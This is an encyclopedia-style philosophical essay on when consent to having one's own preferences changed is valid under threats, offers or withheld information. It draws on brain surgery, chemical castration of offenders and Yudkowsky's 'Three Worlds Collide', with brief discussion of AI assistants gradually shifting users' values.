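# Consent to a change in one's own preferences under threat or with information withheld

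## What it means to consent to a change in one's own preferences

People sometimes consent to having their desires or values changed by surgery, a drug, therapy, persuasion or an AI system. Their consent is valid when it makes permissible a change that would otherwise wrong them. Judging whether it is valid draws on the general theory of consent, which mainly concerns medicine and sex, and on a smaller literature about how preferences change.

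Suppose a man has a violent temper. A surgeon proposes to destroy a small part of his brain in the hope of permanently ending his aggression, and the man signs an "informed consent" form. He is free to leave, and nobody has threatened him. This case simplifies a real one, *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health for the State of Michigan* (Wayne County Circuit Court, 1973), in which the man was also held by the state.

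### What consent does

Before the man signs, the surgeon has a duty to him not to cut into his head. Valid consent releases the surgeon from that duty. *Why does duress undermine consent?* (Dougherty, 2019) uses the example of a haircut. A customer who lets a hairdresser cut their hair makes the haircut permissible, but a customer who agrees because the hairdresser is brandishing the scissors at them does not release the hairdresser from the duty. Someone who breaks a duty of this kind wrongs the person to whom it is owed. That person may demand that the other stop, may take reasonable steps to prevent the act, and afterwards has a claim to an apology and perhaps to compensation.

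The signature on the form is a token of consent, meaning an outward agreement that may or may not have moral force. Consent is valid when it releases the other party. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* says that an act is valid consent to something if and only if the person waives their right against that thing by performing the act. The customer facing the scissors has given only a token. Some apparent agreements are not even tokens, as when one person asks for a kiss and the other says "yes" because he misheard the question as whether he is warm enough.

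Someone can be content with what others are doing to them without ever having agreed to it. *Contentment is not consent* examines this distinction in the law on the liberty of disabled people. It matters here because a person whose preferences have changed may well be content with the change even if they never agreed to it. Philosophers also dispute whether consent needs an outward sign or whether a mental attitude is enough, as Dougherty (2021) notes in *Consent*. In practice, a surgeon or a software company can rely only on the outward sign.

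If this man's consent is valid, the surgeon does not wrong him by cutting into his head, but the operation may still be wrong for other reasons. The surgeon may have promised the hospital not to operate, or another patient may need the theatre more urgently. The surgeon can even wrong the man himself, for instance by choosing the worse of two operations after the man has agreed to either, because consent does not end a doctor's duty of care.

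An act can also be justified without consent. Dougherty imagines someone who kicks a bystander because a gunman will otherwise shoot them. The kick may be justified, but the bystander never agreed to it and still has a complaint and a claim to an apology. Forcing someone to change their preferences might likewise be justified, say to prevent a murder, and still wrong them.

### The right that the person waives

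Consent to brain surgery releases the surgeon from a duty not to cut into the patient's body. A conversation can change someone's preferences without touching their body, so consent to that change can release the other person from a duty only if people also have some right over their minds.

In *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas argues that people have such a right. In his central case, your gloomy housemate, Lucien, will not see a counsellor. While he sleeps, you attach electrodes to his head and pass a small current through the mood centres of his brain. His mood lifts for a week, with no other effects. Most readers will think you have wronged Lucien, although he feels better for it.

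One explanation of the wrong is that you gave him no chance to refuse. Douglas accepts this as a partial explanation, but people often alter each other's minds without asking and wrong nobody, for example by complimenting a stranger on his outfit. He considers several other explanations, including the right over one's own body, and concludes that each leaves some of the wrong unexplained. He explains the rest by a right against mental interference. Weightier considerations can override the corresponding duty, trivial interferences do not breach it, and the person can waive it by consenting.

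It is hard to say what counts as interference. On Douglas's view, stimulating someone's neurons to make them believe it will rain is interference, while truthfully telling them the forecast is merely influence. Deception, threats, rhetoric and framing lie in a wide grey area between the two. The 2024 article gives only a sufficient condition: changing a mental state by purely physical means, with no mental process involved, is interference. In the 2026 book *Protecting Minds*, Douglas goes further and counts a change as interference if it works through processes that are insensitive to the reasons for or against it. This includes some psychological methods, such as subliminal images and the conditioning built into computer-game loot boxes (randomised prizes). *The Mystery of Mental Integrity* is similarly concerned with influences that bypass a person's rational capacities and reliably leave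 them alienated from their own mental states, and it treats direct access to the nervous system as irrelevant in itself.

*Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* proposes a narrower right to psychological continuity. This right protects a person's habitual thoughts, preferences and choices from changes they have not agreed to, but it does so by protecting the underlying neural functioning, so it fits implants much better than chatbots.

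Douglas's argument relies openly on intuitions about cases, so a reader who does not feel that Lucien was wronged will need another basis for accepting it. If he is broadly correct, an influence that infringes no right needs no consent, and a defect in the person's agreement to it does not by itself show that anyone has wronged them. Whether a conversational system needs people's consent to change their preferences would then depend largely on whether it changes them by giving reasons.

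### The three standard conditions

Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose textbook has shaped modern medical ethics, hold that a competent person's consent is valid when the person gives it:

1. intentionally,
2. with understanding, and
3. without controlling influences that determine the decision.

*Coercion and the Neurocorrective Offer* applies this list to interventions that alter the minds of criminal offenders to prevent reoffending. The condition of intention is easy to meet, because a competent offender is unlikely to agree by accident. Understanding is more contentious, because someone must be able to tell the offender enough about the treatment and its likely effects. Most of the controversy has been about controlling influence, since the alternative to treatment is often a longer stay in prison.

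Other lists divide the elements of consent differently. According to *The Devil's Advocate*, a commentary on the Michigan decision, the judges looked for competency, knowledge and voluntariness. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* lists five components: competence, disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and the consent itself. Disclosure is what the doctor tells the patient, and it is little use unless the patient understands it.

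All of these lists concern the person at the moment of decision, in this case what the man with the temper knew and who was pressuring him when he signed. None of them covers what the procedure will do to the values he is using to decide. For most treatments they do not need to, because a procedure such as a hip replacement does not change those values.

### What counts as a preference change

A preference ranks one thing above another. A preference change here means a lasting change in what a person wants or values. It differs from a change of belief about how to get what one already wants. A man who learns that his preferred painkiller damages the liver will switch to another, but he wanted relief without harm all along. Standard rational choice theory explains every change in preference over options this way, as the result of learning something while fundamental preferences stay fixed.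 *A model of non-informational preference change* argues that this account is incomplete. In its model, each option has many dimensions, only some of which motivate the person at a given time, and experience or psychological change can alter which ones do. Someone choosing between two jobs might stop caring about prestige and start caring about the hours without learning anything new about either job.

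News can also change what a person fundamentally wants. A man who hears that his brother has died in a brawl may lose all desire to fight, even though the news has not shown him a better way to reach an old goal. A change is of this kind if the new preference does not follow from the person's older preferences together with the information.

Behaviour can change without a change in desire. A man who stops hitting people because he is afraid of prison, or because a sedative has made him too slow, may want to hit them as much as ever. In the opening case, the Wayne County Circuit Court found that brain surgery of this type had blunted emotions and reduced spontaneous behaviour to varying degrees, and cited a leading practitioner who called it "sedative neurosurgery". An operation presented as removing aggression might therefore only make a man quieter, in which case he would not have got what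 he agreed to. Anyone who equates preferences with patterns of choice, as many economists do, will have trouble describing his complaint.

Preferences also come in levels, a distinction the philosopher Harry Frankfurt set out in 1971. Course notes from Pomona College collect his definitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A second-order volition is a desire for a certain first-order desire to be the one that moves you to act. Lecture notes from MIT describe Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who craves the drug but wants not to crave it. Frankfurt contrasts him with a wanton, who craves the drug and has no view about the craving.

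Two men might sign the same consent form for surgery to change their tempers, but for different reasons. One hates his temper. The other doesn't mind his, and signs because his wife has asked him to. Only the first has a higher-order preference (a preference about which preferences to have) that the operation would satisfy.

### Routes to a changed preference

Argument changes what people want by giving them reasons they can examine and reject. Habituation works more slowly, through repetition, and often without the person noticing. A drug or an operation acts on the brain itself. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* quotes the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, who distinguish indirect interventions, which work through the senses and the person's psychology, from direct ones, which reach the brain some other way. The usual reason for caring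 about the difference is that people have more control over indirect interventions, since they can think about what they consciously see and hear but cannot use reasoning to resist an electric current applied to the brain.

In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew examines how preferences form and how that affects consent. People copy others, rationalise choices they have already made, and come to like what they think they can get. In one of his cases, a family punishes a child for every selfish wish, and the child grows into an adult who sincerely prefers to give things away. Pettigrew thinks that if this adult offers a visitor an ornament, the visitor does some wrong by taking it. In another case, Holt, who never wanted children, has one under heavy social pressure and comes to value parenthood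 by paying close attention to the child. Pettigrew thinks that if Holt later agrees to have a second child, that consent is fully effective. Both people faced unjust pressure, but he thinks the cases differ in how much room the process left each person to make up their own mind.

The way a person's preferences changed affects whether anyone needed their consent to the change, and how much weight to give to what they later agree to because of the new preferences.

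AI assistants change preferences mostly through argument and habituation. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a loop in which the assistant updates its model of the user with each exchange, while repeated use can shift the user's values. Keeping the user's preferences fixed is not neutral either, because an assistant that learns only from past preferences gives no weight to the person the user might become and may keep them from experiences that would have helped them grow.

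*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences. It estimates the person's expected preferences at each point under the system's influence and compares them with those expected under a reference policy, which represents how the person would otherwise have developed. One limit applies to the total gap over a period and another to the size of each step, to prevent both large drift and sudden jumps. The paper presents this as a "meta-preference", a higher-order preference about how one's preferences change. For example, a user might be willing to change, but not quickly and not mainly because of the system. The limits depend on the choice of reference policy, and the paper acknowledges that culture and stage of life affect which one is appropriate.

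### Three features that make this object of consent unusual

Changing a person's preferences changes the standard by which he judges the outcome. Part of the purpose of informed consent, according to *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, is to help patients choose the option that best fits their own values. That aim is clear enough for a hip replacement. But suppose the man with the temper values his readiness to fight as a form of loyalty to his friends, and the operation would remove both the readiness and the value he places on it. He would lose something important by the values he has when he signs, but nothing by the values he will have afterwards. He can know all this in advance and still not know which set of values to use. The difficulty is worse for a transformative experience, because he cannot grasp beforehand what his new outlook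 would be like.

People who judge a change in their own preferences afterwards do so with the changed preferences. Doctors ordinarily find out whether a treatment has worked partly by asking the patient, but a patient whose operation changed his preferences might be satisfied whether or not it did him any good. If it left him apathetic, he might complain very little. Regret is open to the same doubt, since it also comes from someone whose values have shifted. Retrospective endorsement, the approval a person gives afterwards, may still count for something, but it is not independent evidence that the change was good for them.

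Finally, the change may remove a person's wish to withdraw. *Evaluating the quality of informed consent and contemporary clinical practices*, a study of doctors in South Africa, restates the rule that a patient can withdraw consent at any time. This rule protects only people who might still want to withdraw. A man halfway through a course of a drug that alters his values may have lost the concern that would have made him stop.

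A change in preferences can remove the wish to undo it. This problem is different from irreversibility, although the two can occur together. A law review note on the Michigan case *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health* describes the effect of psychosurgery on personality as immediate, extensive, irreversible and impossible for the subject to resist. A drug's effects might be fully reversible, yet the people who take it might never ask to reverse them. *Contentment is not consent* stresses that the objections of people who cannot give valid consent still carry moral and legal force. That protection is also at risk, because a person who has stopped minding does not object. With an AI assistant, users could gradually lose the wish to object while remaining free to close the application at any time.

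These features are stronger in some cases than in others. If treatment removes the unwilling addict's craving and leaves his higher-order preference intact, he can judge the result by the same standard that led him to seek help, and he can still want to stop if the treatment goes wrong. The man who signed to please his wife has no comparable standard that stays the same throughout treatment.

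## Ultimatums: telling threats from offers

Suppose the sister of the man with the violent temper pays the rent on his flat, and she tells him she will stop unless he has the operation. This is an ultimatum, a take-it-or-leave-it proposal with a stated consequence for refusal. Whether his signature counts as valid consent depends partly on whether she has threatened him or made him an offer, because a threat can invalidate consent and an ordinary offer usually does not. We can't tell which it is from her wording alone, since she could have made the same proposal by promising to keep paying if he has the operation.

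### Nozick's account of coercion

Most later writers on coercion start from a 1969 essay by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. As *Coercion and the Neurocorrective Offer* summarises his account, one person (P) coerces another (Q) into an action when six conditions hold:

1. P aims to get Q to perform the action. If the sister stops paying only because she has lost her job, she is not coercing her brother, even if he then has the operation in the hope of finding work.
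2. P communicates a claim to Q. A brother who merely guesses what his sister wants has received no ultimatum.
3. The claim indicates that if Q does not perform the action, P will bring about a consequence that makes refusing less desirable to Q than complying. Here, he would lose the flat.
4. Q finds the claim credible. The sister may be bluffing, as long as he believes her.
5. Q performs the action. If he refuses and moves out, she has only tried to coerce him.
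6. Part of Q's reason for performing it is to make the consequence less likely. If he has the operation purely because he hates his temper, she has not coerced him.

A harmless proposal can also seem to meet the third condition. Someone who offers a woman £100 for her purse makes keeping it less attractive than selling it, because she forgoes £100 by keeping it. Nozick distinguishes threats from offers using a baseline, which is the normal and expected course of events had nobody made the proposal. The proposal is an offer if a rational person would willingly move from the baseline to the situation it creates, and a threat if not. For Nozick, a rational person can resist temptations that they think they ought to resist, so an invitation to a casino does not become a threat just because a recovering gambler wishes nobody had invited him.

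Numbers can illustrate the test by scoring how good each situation is for the man, judged by his current values. With his rent paid and his temper unchanged, he is at 10. After his sister's ultimatum, he can agree and have 6, or refuse and have 2. His best option is now worse than what he had, so he would not willingly have moved into this situation, and the ultimatum is a threat.

Now suppose she has never paid his rent and he is about to lose the flat, which puts him at 2. She tells him she will pay if he has the operation. Agreeing is again worth 6 and refusing 2, but this time refusing leaves him no worse off than before, so she has made him an offer. It would still be an offer if he found it unattractive, because he could turn it down.

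He gains 4 points by agreeing in both versions, so if pressure means the gap between agreeing and refusing, the pressure is the same. But his sister made his situation worse only in the first version. Nozick thinks a choice is not fully voluntary, even when it is the sensible one, if another person has first moved the chooser into a worse situation against their will.

### The expected baseline and the moral baseline

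The "normal" course of events could mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Suppose the man's sister controls money that his parents left him and has wrongly kept it from him for years. He is at 2, but he is entitled to 10. She says she will release part of the money if he has the operation, which would bring him to 6. This is an offer when compared with what he expected, but a threat to keep withholding his money when compared with what she owes him.

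Nozick's own example is a slave whose owner beats him every morning, for reasons unconnected with his behaviour. One day the owner says that he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave does what he asks. The slave expected to be beaten, so the proposal is an offer when measured against the expected baseline. Most people nevertheless think that the owner is coercing him. When the expected and moral baselines diverge, Nozick uses whichever one the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten at all, so the proposal counts as a threat.

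The philosopher Alan Wertheimer uses only the moral baseline when judging whether consent is valid, and he derives it from people's rights. He and Franklin Miller hold that coercion invalidates a person's consent only when the other party proposes to violate that person's rights, or not to fulfil an obligation to them, if they refuse. They agree with Nozick about the slave and would reach the same verdict about the withheld inheritance.

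Wertheimer's account differs from Nozick's 1969 rule when a person expects more than they are entitled to. Suppose a sister who has been paying her brother's rent out of kindness says she will stop unless he consents to brain surgery. He expects her to keep paying, and prefers that, so on Nozick's rule she has threatened him. On Wertheimer's account she has only proposed to stop giving him a present, unless her years of payment have given him some claim to notice. A company that has always run a free service, and now makes access depend on agreeing to something, is in a similar position. Wertheimer's account protects people's freedom to attach conditions to their generosity, but it also means that a man who has come to depend on his sister could validly consent to brain surgery to keep his home. Nozick himself had moved towards a rights-based baseline by 1974.

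Other philosophers object that a rights-based baseline does not fit what people ordinarily mean by a voluntary choice. Serena Olsaretti points out that a justly imprisoned man is not in prison voluntarily, even though the state violates none of his rights by keeping him there. David Zimmerman objects that rights-based accounts fail to connect coercion with the loss of freedom.

These are good objections to Wertheimer's approach as an account of voluntariness, but they do less damage to it as an account of valid consent. Suppose a tenant in arrears agrees to a repayment plan because the landlord will otherwise sue. The tenant is under heavy pressure and would much rather not pay, but the landlord is still entitled to rely on the agreement. If validity depends on whether the other party wronged the person in obtaining the "yes", an account of valid consent has to refer to rights.

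### Proposals that mix a threat with an offer

Philosophers sometimes call a proposal a "throffer" if it combines a reward for agreeing with a penalty for refusing. Suppose that the sister pays half of her brother's rent, which puts him at 5. She says that she will pay all of it if he has the operation and none of it if he doesn't. If agreeing is worth 6 and refusing is worth 2, the proposal counts as an offer under Nozick's test, because he would willingly move from 5 to 6. But she has also taken away his option of staying at 5.

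One way to find out whether the penalty mattered is to imagine the proposal without it. If she had promised only the extra rent, he would have compared 6 with 5 and agreed anyway. If he valued his temper more, so that agreeing was worth only 4, he would turn down the extra rent on its own and agree to the full proposal only because refusing would leave him at 2. Nozick's test gives the same answer in this second case, since the package as a whole leaves him worse off, at 4 instead of 5.

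People rarely have such definite numbers in mind when they decide about their own desires. A man who is unsure whether he wants to be rid of his quick temper might put off the decision for a year if his sister only promised him a reward, but with a penalty attached he has to decide by the end of the month. The penalty then affects his choice even if, on reflection, he would have found the reward sufficient.

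### Whether an offer can coerce

Zimmerman accepts that the slave owner's proposal is an offer and concludes that some offers are coercive. On his account, an offer is coercive when the person making it actively prevents the recipient from being in a different starting position that the recipient would strongly prefer. The slave owner does this, and so does the sister who withholds the inheritance, but the sister who has never paid any rent does not.

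The preferred starting position also has to be feasible. Someone selling old CDs for £5 would rather sell them for £1 million, but a buyer who offers £5 is not coercing them. Zimmerman also suggests, more tentatively, that the proposer must be keeping the recipient in the bad position in order to use it to get agreement.

Joel Feinberg drops the requirement that the proposer be responsible for the other person's bad position. In his best-known example, a woman's son will die without expensive surgery, and a millionaire will pay for it if she becomes his mistress. The millionaire did not cause the illness, but Feinberg thinks the offer is still coercive, because her only alternative is intolerable and the millionaire uses that fact to make her do what he wants. His terms are as hard for her to refuse as those of a gunman threatening to shoot her son. To distinguish coercive offers from ordinary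 temptations, Feinberg requires that at least one of the alternatives be a very great evil, and that there be a large gap between the value of what the proposer offers and the burden of what he demands.

Feinberg nevertheless thinks that the mother's consent is valid. Her choice is less voluntary than it might have been, but still voluntary enough to count. If the millionaire had deliberately put the child in danger so that he could make the offer, her consent would almost always be invalid. *Coercion and the Neurocorrective Offer* notes that Feinberg does not explain why who created the mother's predicament affects whether her consent is valid but not whether the offer is coercive.

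These philosophers disagree less about when consent is valid than about how to use the word "coercion". All of them would say that consent is normally invalid when the proposer has wrongly put someone in a bad position and then sets a condition for letting them out. They disagree about cases in which the proposer deliberately put someone in a bad position but was entitled to do so. One example is a state that justly imprisons an offender and then offers him a shorter sentence.

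### A shorter sentence in exchange for altered desires

States have made this kind of offer mainly to sex offenders. The usual treatment is chemical castration, which uses drugs to lower testosterone and weaken sexual desire. Pugh and Douglas, in *Neurointerventions as Criminal Rehabilitation*, report that treatments acting directly on offenders' brains have most often been a condition of parole or early release. The same issue arises with methadone for offenders with drug addictions, the subject of *When is coercive methadone therapy justified?*.

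An early objection was that the prisoner has too few options to choose freely. William Green made it in 1986 about convicted rapists who had to choose between a long sentence and castration by drugs or surgery. The Council of Europe's anti-torture committee raised a similar worry in 2009 about surgical castration in the Czech Republic. Douglas, Bonte and colleagues recount in *Coercion, Incarceration, and Chemical Castration* (2013) that the committee found men could end up acquiescing because they thought surgery was their only way to avoid indefinite confinement.

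The usual reply compares the prisoner with a severely ill patient who must choose between an unpleasant treatment and death. The patient's options are at least as bad, yet doctors still treat the patient's consent as valid, so a shortage of good options cannot be enough to invalidate consent. A defender of the objection can answer that a disease restricted the patient's options, whereas other people deliberately restricted the prisoner's. That difference is real, but it again raises the question of whether those people were entitled to do so.

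Douglas and colleagues also cite some evidence that imprisoned offenders who agree to such treatments do not regard the conditions as coercive. The evidence counts against the claim that the offer overwhelms everyone who receives it, but it cannot show that their consent is valid, because on any of the baseline accounts someone can face a threat without feeling coerced.

The main accounts give different verdicts on the prisoner, and each depends on a further assumption:

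| Account | Does the offer coerce him? | Is his consent valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick; Wertheimer and Miller | No, if his imprisonment is just | Yes, if nothing else is wrong with it |
| Zimmerman | Yes, if the state is actively keeping him from a feasible situation that he would strongly prefer, and perhaps only if it does so to get his agreement | No, if the offer coerces him |
| Feinberg | Yes, if the offer is coercive in intent and effect | Usually, unless whoever makes the offer deliberately created his vulnerable position |

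Feinberg's verdict also depends on who makes the offer. John McMillan imagines a psychiatrist telling an offender that he is more likely to be released if he agrees to treatment. Like the millionaire, the psychiatrist did not create the bad situation and has no duty to do anything else about it, but may still be using it to influence the offender's decision. McMillan concludes that the offer may well be coercive, but does not claim that it invalidates consent. The comparison with the millionaire is weaker if the state makes the offer, because the state imprisoned the offender.

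Wertheimer and Miller reply that there are no coercive offers. The psychiatrist does not propose to violate any of the prisoner's rights if the prisoner refuses, so in their sense of the word nobody is coercing him. Both sides think that the prisoner's consent can be valid. Critics who cite the severely ill patient against McMillan therefore do not refute him, since he can accept that illness puts pressure on a patient without invalidating the patient's consent.

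#### Whether the sentence is really shorter

This assumes that the prisoner gains something by agreeing. Suppose he would have served five years before the programme existed, and now serves two if he takes the drug and five if he refuses. But judges who know about the programme might start handing down seven years and reducing the sentence to five for anyone who agrees. The prisoner would then have to take the drug just to serve his original five years. The two-year reduction looks like an offer, but compared with a world without the programme it is a threat, because refusing adds two years to his sentence.

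Douglas and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that refusal never lengthens a sentence, though they note that this is not true in Florida. Courts there can order the drug in addition to prison but not in exchange for a shorter term, and an offender who later refuses it may face a new felony conviction. Belgium is harder to classify. Authorities can make psychiatric treatment a condition of parole but cannot specify the drug, and the offender must explicitly agree to take it. If he declines and they judge him dangerous, they may keep him in prison or send him back. Whether he has lost anything by declining depends on how they would have treated him if the drug had not existed, which is very hard to establish in any one case.

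#### What could be wrong with the offer if consent is valid

An offer can be objectionable even if it leaves consent valid. Holmen and Dore-Horgan, in *The Neurocorrective Offer and Manipulative Pressure*, argue that some neurocorrective offers put manipulative pressure on offenders, which falls short of coercion but isn't persuasion.

Another worry is that early release is too tempting. *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths* discusses the view that a reduced sentence is an undue influence unless the treatment also benefits the offender medically. It replies that non-medical benefits should count too, and that an offender considering a proposal from the state is in a different situation from, say, a poor person recruited for a medical experiment.

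In *Voluntary Rehabilitation?*, Bomann-Larsen (2011) argues that an offender can meet the formal criteria for informed consent even in coercive circumstances, but that his consent releases the state only if the state was also in the right position to make the offer. A gambler's wife can tell him that she will leave unless he stops gambling, but it would be inappropriate for almost anyone else to set him a condition like that. In Bomann-Larsen's view, the state may offer to treat only the behaviour for which it convicted the offender, because that is what he has to answer to the state for. After an assault, it could offer the man with the temper a drug for aggression, but not early release for losing his taste for gambling or his dislike of authority.

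This restriction is especially attractive for preference change because it stops the state from using a conviction for one offence to redesign someone's character. In *Neurotechnological Behavioural Treatment of Criminal Offenders*, Ryberg and Petersen (2011) think that Bomann-Larsen's argument does not support it. She says that an inappropriate offer fails to respect the other person as a moral equal, but they find this too vague to show which offers are inappropriate. She allows someone to charge a little money for help with a minor problem, and condemns anyone who demands all of a drowning man's money to pull him out of the water. There are many cases between these two, and it is not obvious where offers stop respecting the other person as an equal.

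Their second objection is that preventing future crime is surely the state's business too. If there is strong evidence that a man convicted of one crime will soon commit a different one, it is hard to see why the state may offer to treat only the first tendency. Bomann-Larsen could reply that the second tendency has not yet led the man to do anything he must answer for. This assumes that the state's authority over an offender's desires comes from his guilt. Someone who thinks that authority comes from the need to protect the public will not accept the reply.

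#### The argument from autonomy

Douglas and colleagues argue that the state may sometimes offer the prisoner the drug even if he cannot give valid consent. A standard reason for requiring consent to medical treatment is to protect patients' autonomy, roughly their control over their own lives. If the drug would increase the prisoner's control over his life, withholding it for lack of valid consent could defeat that purpose.

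Douglas and colleagues give the example of Jeremy, a 55-year-old man who is five years into an eight-year sentence for raping a child. He hates his sexual desires and experiences them as intrusions that he can't keep out of his mind for more than a few minutes. He agrees to take the drug as part of a parole agreement. The desires become weaker and less frequent, and he can pursue other interests. They argue that treatment makes Jeremy more autonomous afterwards by weakening desires he rejects and getting him out of prison sooner. They add that the offer itself makes him more autonomous straight away, because it gives him two options instead of one.

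The argument works well for Jeremy, whose higher-order preference is to be rid of the desires, but less well for an offender who is proud of his. Douglas and colleagues concede that weakening such an offender's desires might not increase his autonomy. They also concede that an extra option can reduce autonomy, as giving a heroin addict access to heroin may. They assume that the drug prevents at least some offenders from reoffending, but acknowledge that the evidence is not robust. In one review they cite, only two of six studies of chemical castration found a significant reduction in reoffending.

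The extra option may also change how other people treat the prisoner. Once the drug exists, a parole board may take his refusal to use it as a sign that he is dangerous. He then has more options, but we can no longer assume that refusing leaves him as well off as he was before the drug existed.

Unjust imprisonment also limits the argument. Douglas and colleagues compare it to a kidnapping in which the kidnapper offers to return a child for a ransom. The offer gives the parent an option they would otherwise lack, but the kidnapper should release the child for nothing. If prisons are violent or deny inmates basic medical care, the state should improve them first, and it cannot treat the prisoner's present situation as a fair starting point.

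Even where the argument succeeds, it shows only that the state may make the offer. If the prisoner's consent is invalid, a doctor who gives him the drug may still wrong him, much as someone can be justified in kicking a bystander and still owe them an apology. Douglas and colleagues present autonomy as one consideration among several, and do not conclude that states should adopt the policy all things considered. Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen (2025), in *The Positive Dimension*, ask whether offenders have a right to be offered treatment for the sake of their autonomy. If they do, a state that never makes the offer also fails them.

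Some people fear that offering the drug will lead states to impose it. Pugh and Douglas reply that anyone who justifies the offer by the prisoner's consent already has a clear principle for rejecting compulsion. In practice, governments may consider voluntary and mandatory schemes at once. Forsberg and Douglas (2025), in *Why mandatory chemical castration could be ethically acceptable*, report that Shabana Mahmood, then the UK's justice secretary, was considering a national programme of voluntary chemical castration while examining whether to make it mandatory. A mandatory scheme would change the expected baseline. If the prisoner will receive the drug whatever he says, a proposal to release him early in return for his cooperation leaves him no worse off than he expected to be, and so counts as an offer.

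### An ultimatum to a whole species

In the science-fiction novella *Three Worlds Collide*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagines a proposal to alter the desires of all humans. A human starship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat their own children and believe this is right. The Super Happy People, whose technology is far ahead of humanity's, find suffering intolerable and want to remove it from both other species.

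Under the Super Happy People's proposal, humans would no longer feel pain or embarrassment, and would want to eat their own young, though only before the young become conscious. The Super Happy People would also change themselves, adopting some human values, such as art and humour. The Babyeaters reject the terms offered to them, but the Super Happy People plan to change the Babyeaters anyway. Akon, who commands the human ship, accepts the terms for humans.

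Suppose humanity was at 10 before the encounter, would be at 6 after the agreed changes, and would be at 2 after changes imposed by force. The proposal is a threat if the expected baseline is life before the ships met, but an offer of better terms if the baseline is what humans could expect once they had met a species able to overpower them. The expected baseline therefore depends on the moment chosen, and a sufficiently powerful party can lower it simply by arriving. Nozick's rule avoids this result by using the baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat.

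Under the moral baseline, the verdict is the same only if humans are entitled to remain as they are. The Super Happy People in Yudkowsky's *Three Worlds Collide* would deny this. They think they should stop humans from letting children suffer pain, so they see themselves as more like a state dealing with an offender than like a robber. The human crew can't dismiss that reasoning quickly, because they are horrified by the Babyeaters and want to save the Babyeaters' children. Wertheimer's account can't be used to classify the ultimatum as a threat or an offer until someone settles which species is correct about its rights.

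The aliens' intentions also matter. If they will alter humanity in the same way whatever Akon replies, they have attached no consequence to refusal. Nozick's third condition then fails, and the aliens have only announced what they are going to do. Akon's "yes" would be token consent, giving them no permission they did not already claim to have.

Even without a threat, it is doubtful whether Akon could consent for everyone. One person can normally waive another's right only with that person's authorisation, or as the guardian of someone who cannot decide for themselves. Akon has authority only over a ship. An elected world government would have a much better claim to speak for humanity, but a majority vote does not ordinarily entitle a surgeon to operate on the people who voted against. A representative can promise that their side will not resist, and can bargain for better terms. But if each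 person has a right against interference with their mind, that promise does not release the aliens from their duty to each person who never agreed. Parents might claim to decide for their children, but their authority to consent to medical treatment is supposed to serve the child's interests, and the two species disagree about whether a life without pain would be good for a human child.

In one of the story's two endings, which Yudkowsky calls the True Ending, the ship's Confessor stuns Akon. The Confessor's job is to stun a commander who goes mad, but he stuns Akon, who is sane, because Akon would keep his word to the aliens. The crew then blow up a star to cut the aliens off from the rest of humanity. The fifteen billion people in that star system have less than four hours to evacuate, and nobody has asked them whether they would rather be altered or die. The Confessor has no more authority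 to refuse on their behalf than Akon had to accept.

According to All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, many readers prefer the other ending, in which humanity accepts the change. They may be right that accepting is the better choice, but that does not by itself make the consent valid. Handing one's purse to an armed robber is usually better than refusing, and the robber still has no right to it.

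## Why threats and captivity can invalidate consent

If a man agrees to brain surgery because someone has threatened him, most people would say his agreement doesn't count. The natural explanation is that he didn't agree voluntarily, because the threat left him so little choice that the decision was hardly his own.

Dougherty tests this explanation with two stories about a nightclub. In both, the owner is short of money and an unfashionable customer wants to get into the VIP area. In Boycott, he says he will stop coming if she keeps him out, which would cost the club $1,000 in profit. In Slander, he says he will spread false rumours if she keeps him out, which would also cost it $1,000. She lets him in both times. Her consent is valid in Boycott and invalid in Slander, even though she faces the same loss in each and is equally constrained in refusing. If pressure invalidated consent by making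 it involuntary, her consent would be valid in both cases or invalid in both.

The two threats differ because the customer is entitled to take his business elsewhere but not to spread lies about the club. This difference is much harder to see in business than in a short example. Kiener and Patterson point out in *Economic duress as contextual disqualification* that contract law has long struggled to separate hard bargaining from economic duress.

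Someone could defend the natural explanation by using "voluntary" to mean "free from coercion". The owner's consent would then be involuntary only in Slander, but calling it involuntary would just restate that she gave it under duress. Harry Frankfurt has a more informative view, that a coerced person acts on a motive they do not want to act on. But in Slander the owner does want to act on her wish to save $1,000, given her situation, and she wants to just as much in Boycott.

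### Explanations that cover only some of the cases

Consent given to avoid harm can be invalid even when nobody is trying to control the person's decision, as two of Dougherty's cases show. In Warning, a man knows that he will lose his self-control and smash a woman's glasses unless she lets him pinch her, and he tells her so out of concern for her. He isn't trying to manipulate her, but her "yes" still gives him no right to pinch her. In Reputation, the man says nothing. The woman learns from a reliable witness that he smashes the glasses of people who refuse, so she lets him pinch her, and her consent is invalid whatever he intended.

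Another explanation, that the penalty would violate the consenter's rights, does not cover every case. In Distant Bomb, a terrorist will set off a bomb in a city unless a farmer who lives elsewhere agrees to be pinched. The farmer's consent is invalid even though the explosion would violate other people's rights and not his.

The philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil has a broader explanation, which covers the farmer. She thinks coercion invalidates consent by taking away an option the person is entitled to, such as refusing the pinch without anyone being blown up. Dougherty objects with a case called Crockery Dilemma, adapted from one by Hallie Liberto. A bully will smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot. The bystander can't stop him. The woman would rather lose the teapot, so she asks the bystander to smash it. The bully has taken away her option of keeping both, but the bystander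 does not wrong her by doing as she asks.

A threat can invalidate consent even when it comes from someone other than the person who receives the consent. In Third-Party Acquiescence, a bully will smash a woman's glasses unless she asks a stranger to pinch her. The stranger knows that her glasses are safe as soon as she asks, whether or not he pinches her. If he pinches her anyway, he wrongs her, although he has threatened nobody.

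Cases with three parties matter especially for preference change because the one pressing for the change is often not the one who carries it out. For example, a sister or a court may apply the pressure, while a surgeon receives the signed consent form.

### The Complaint Principle

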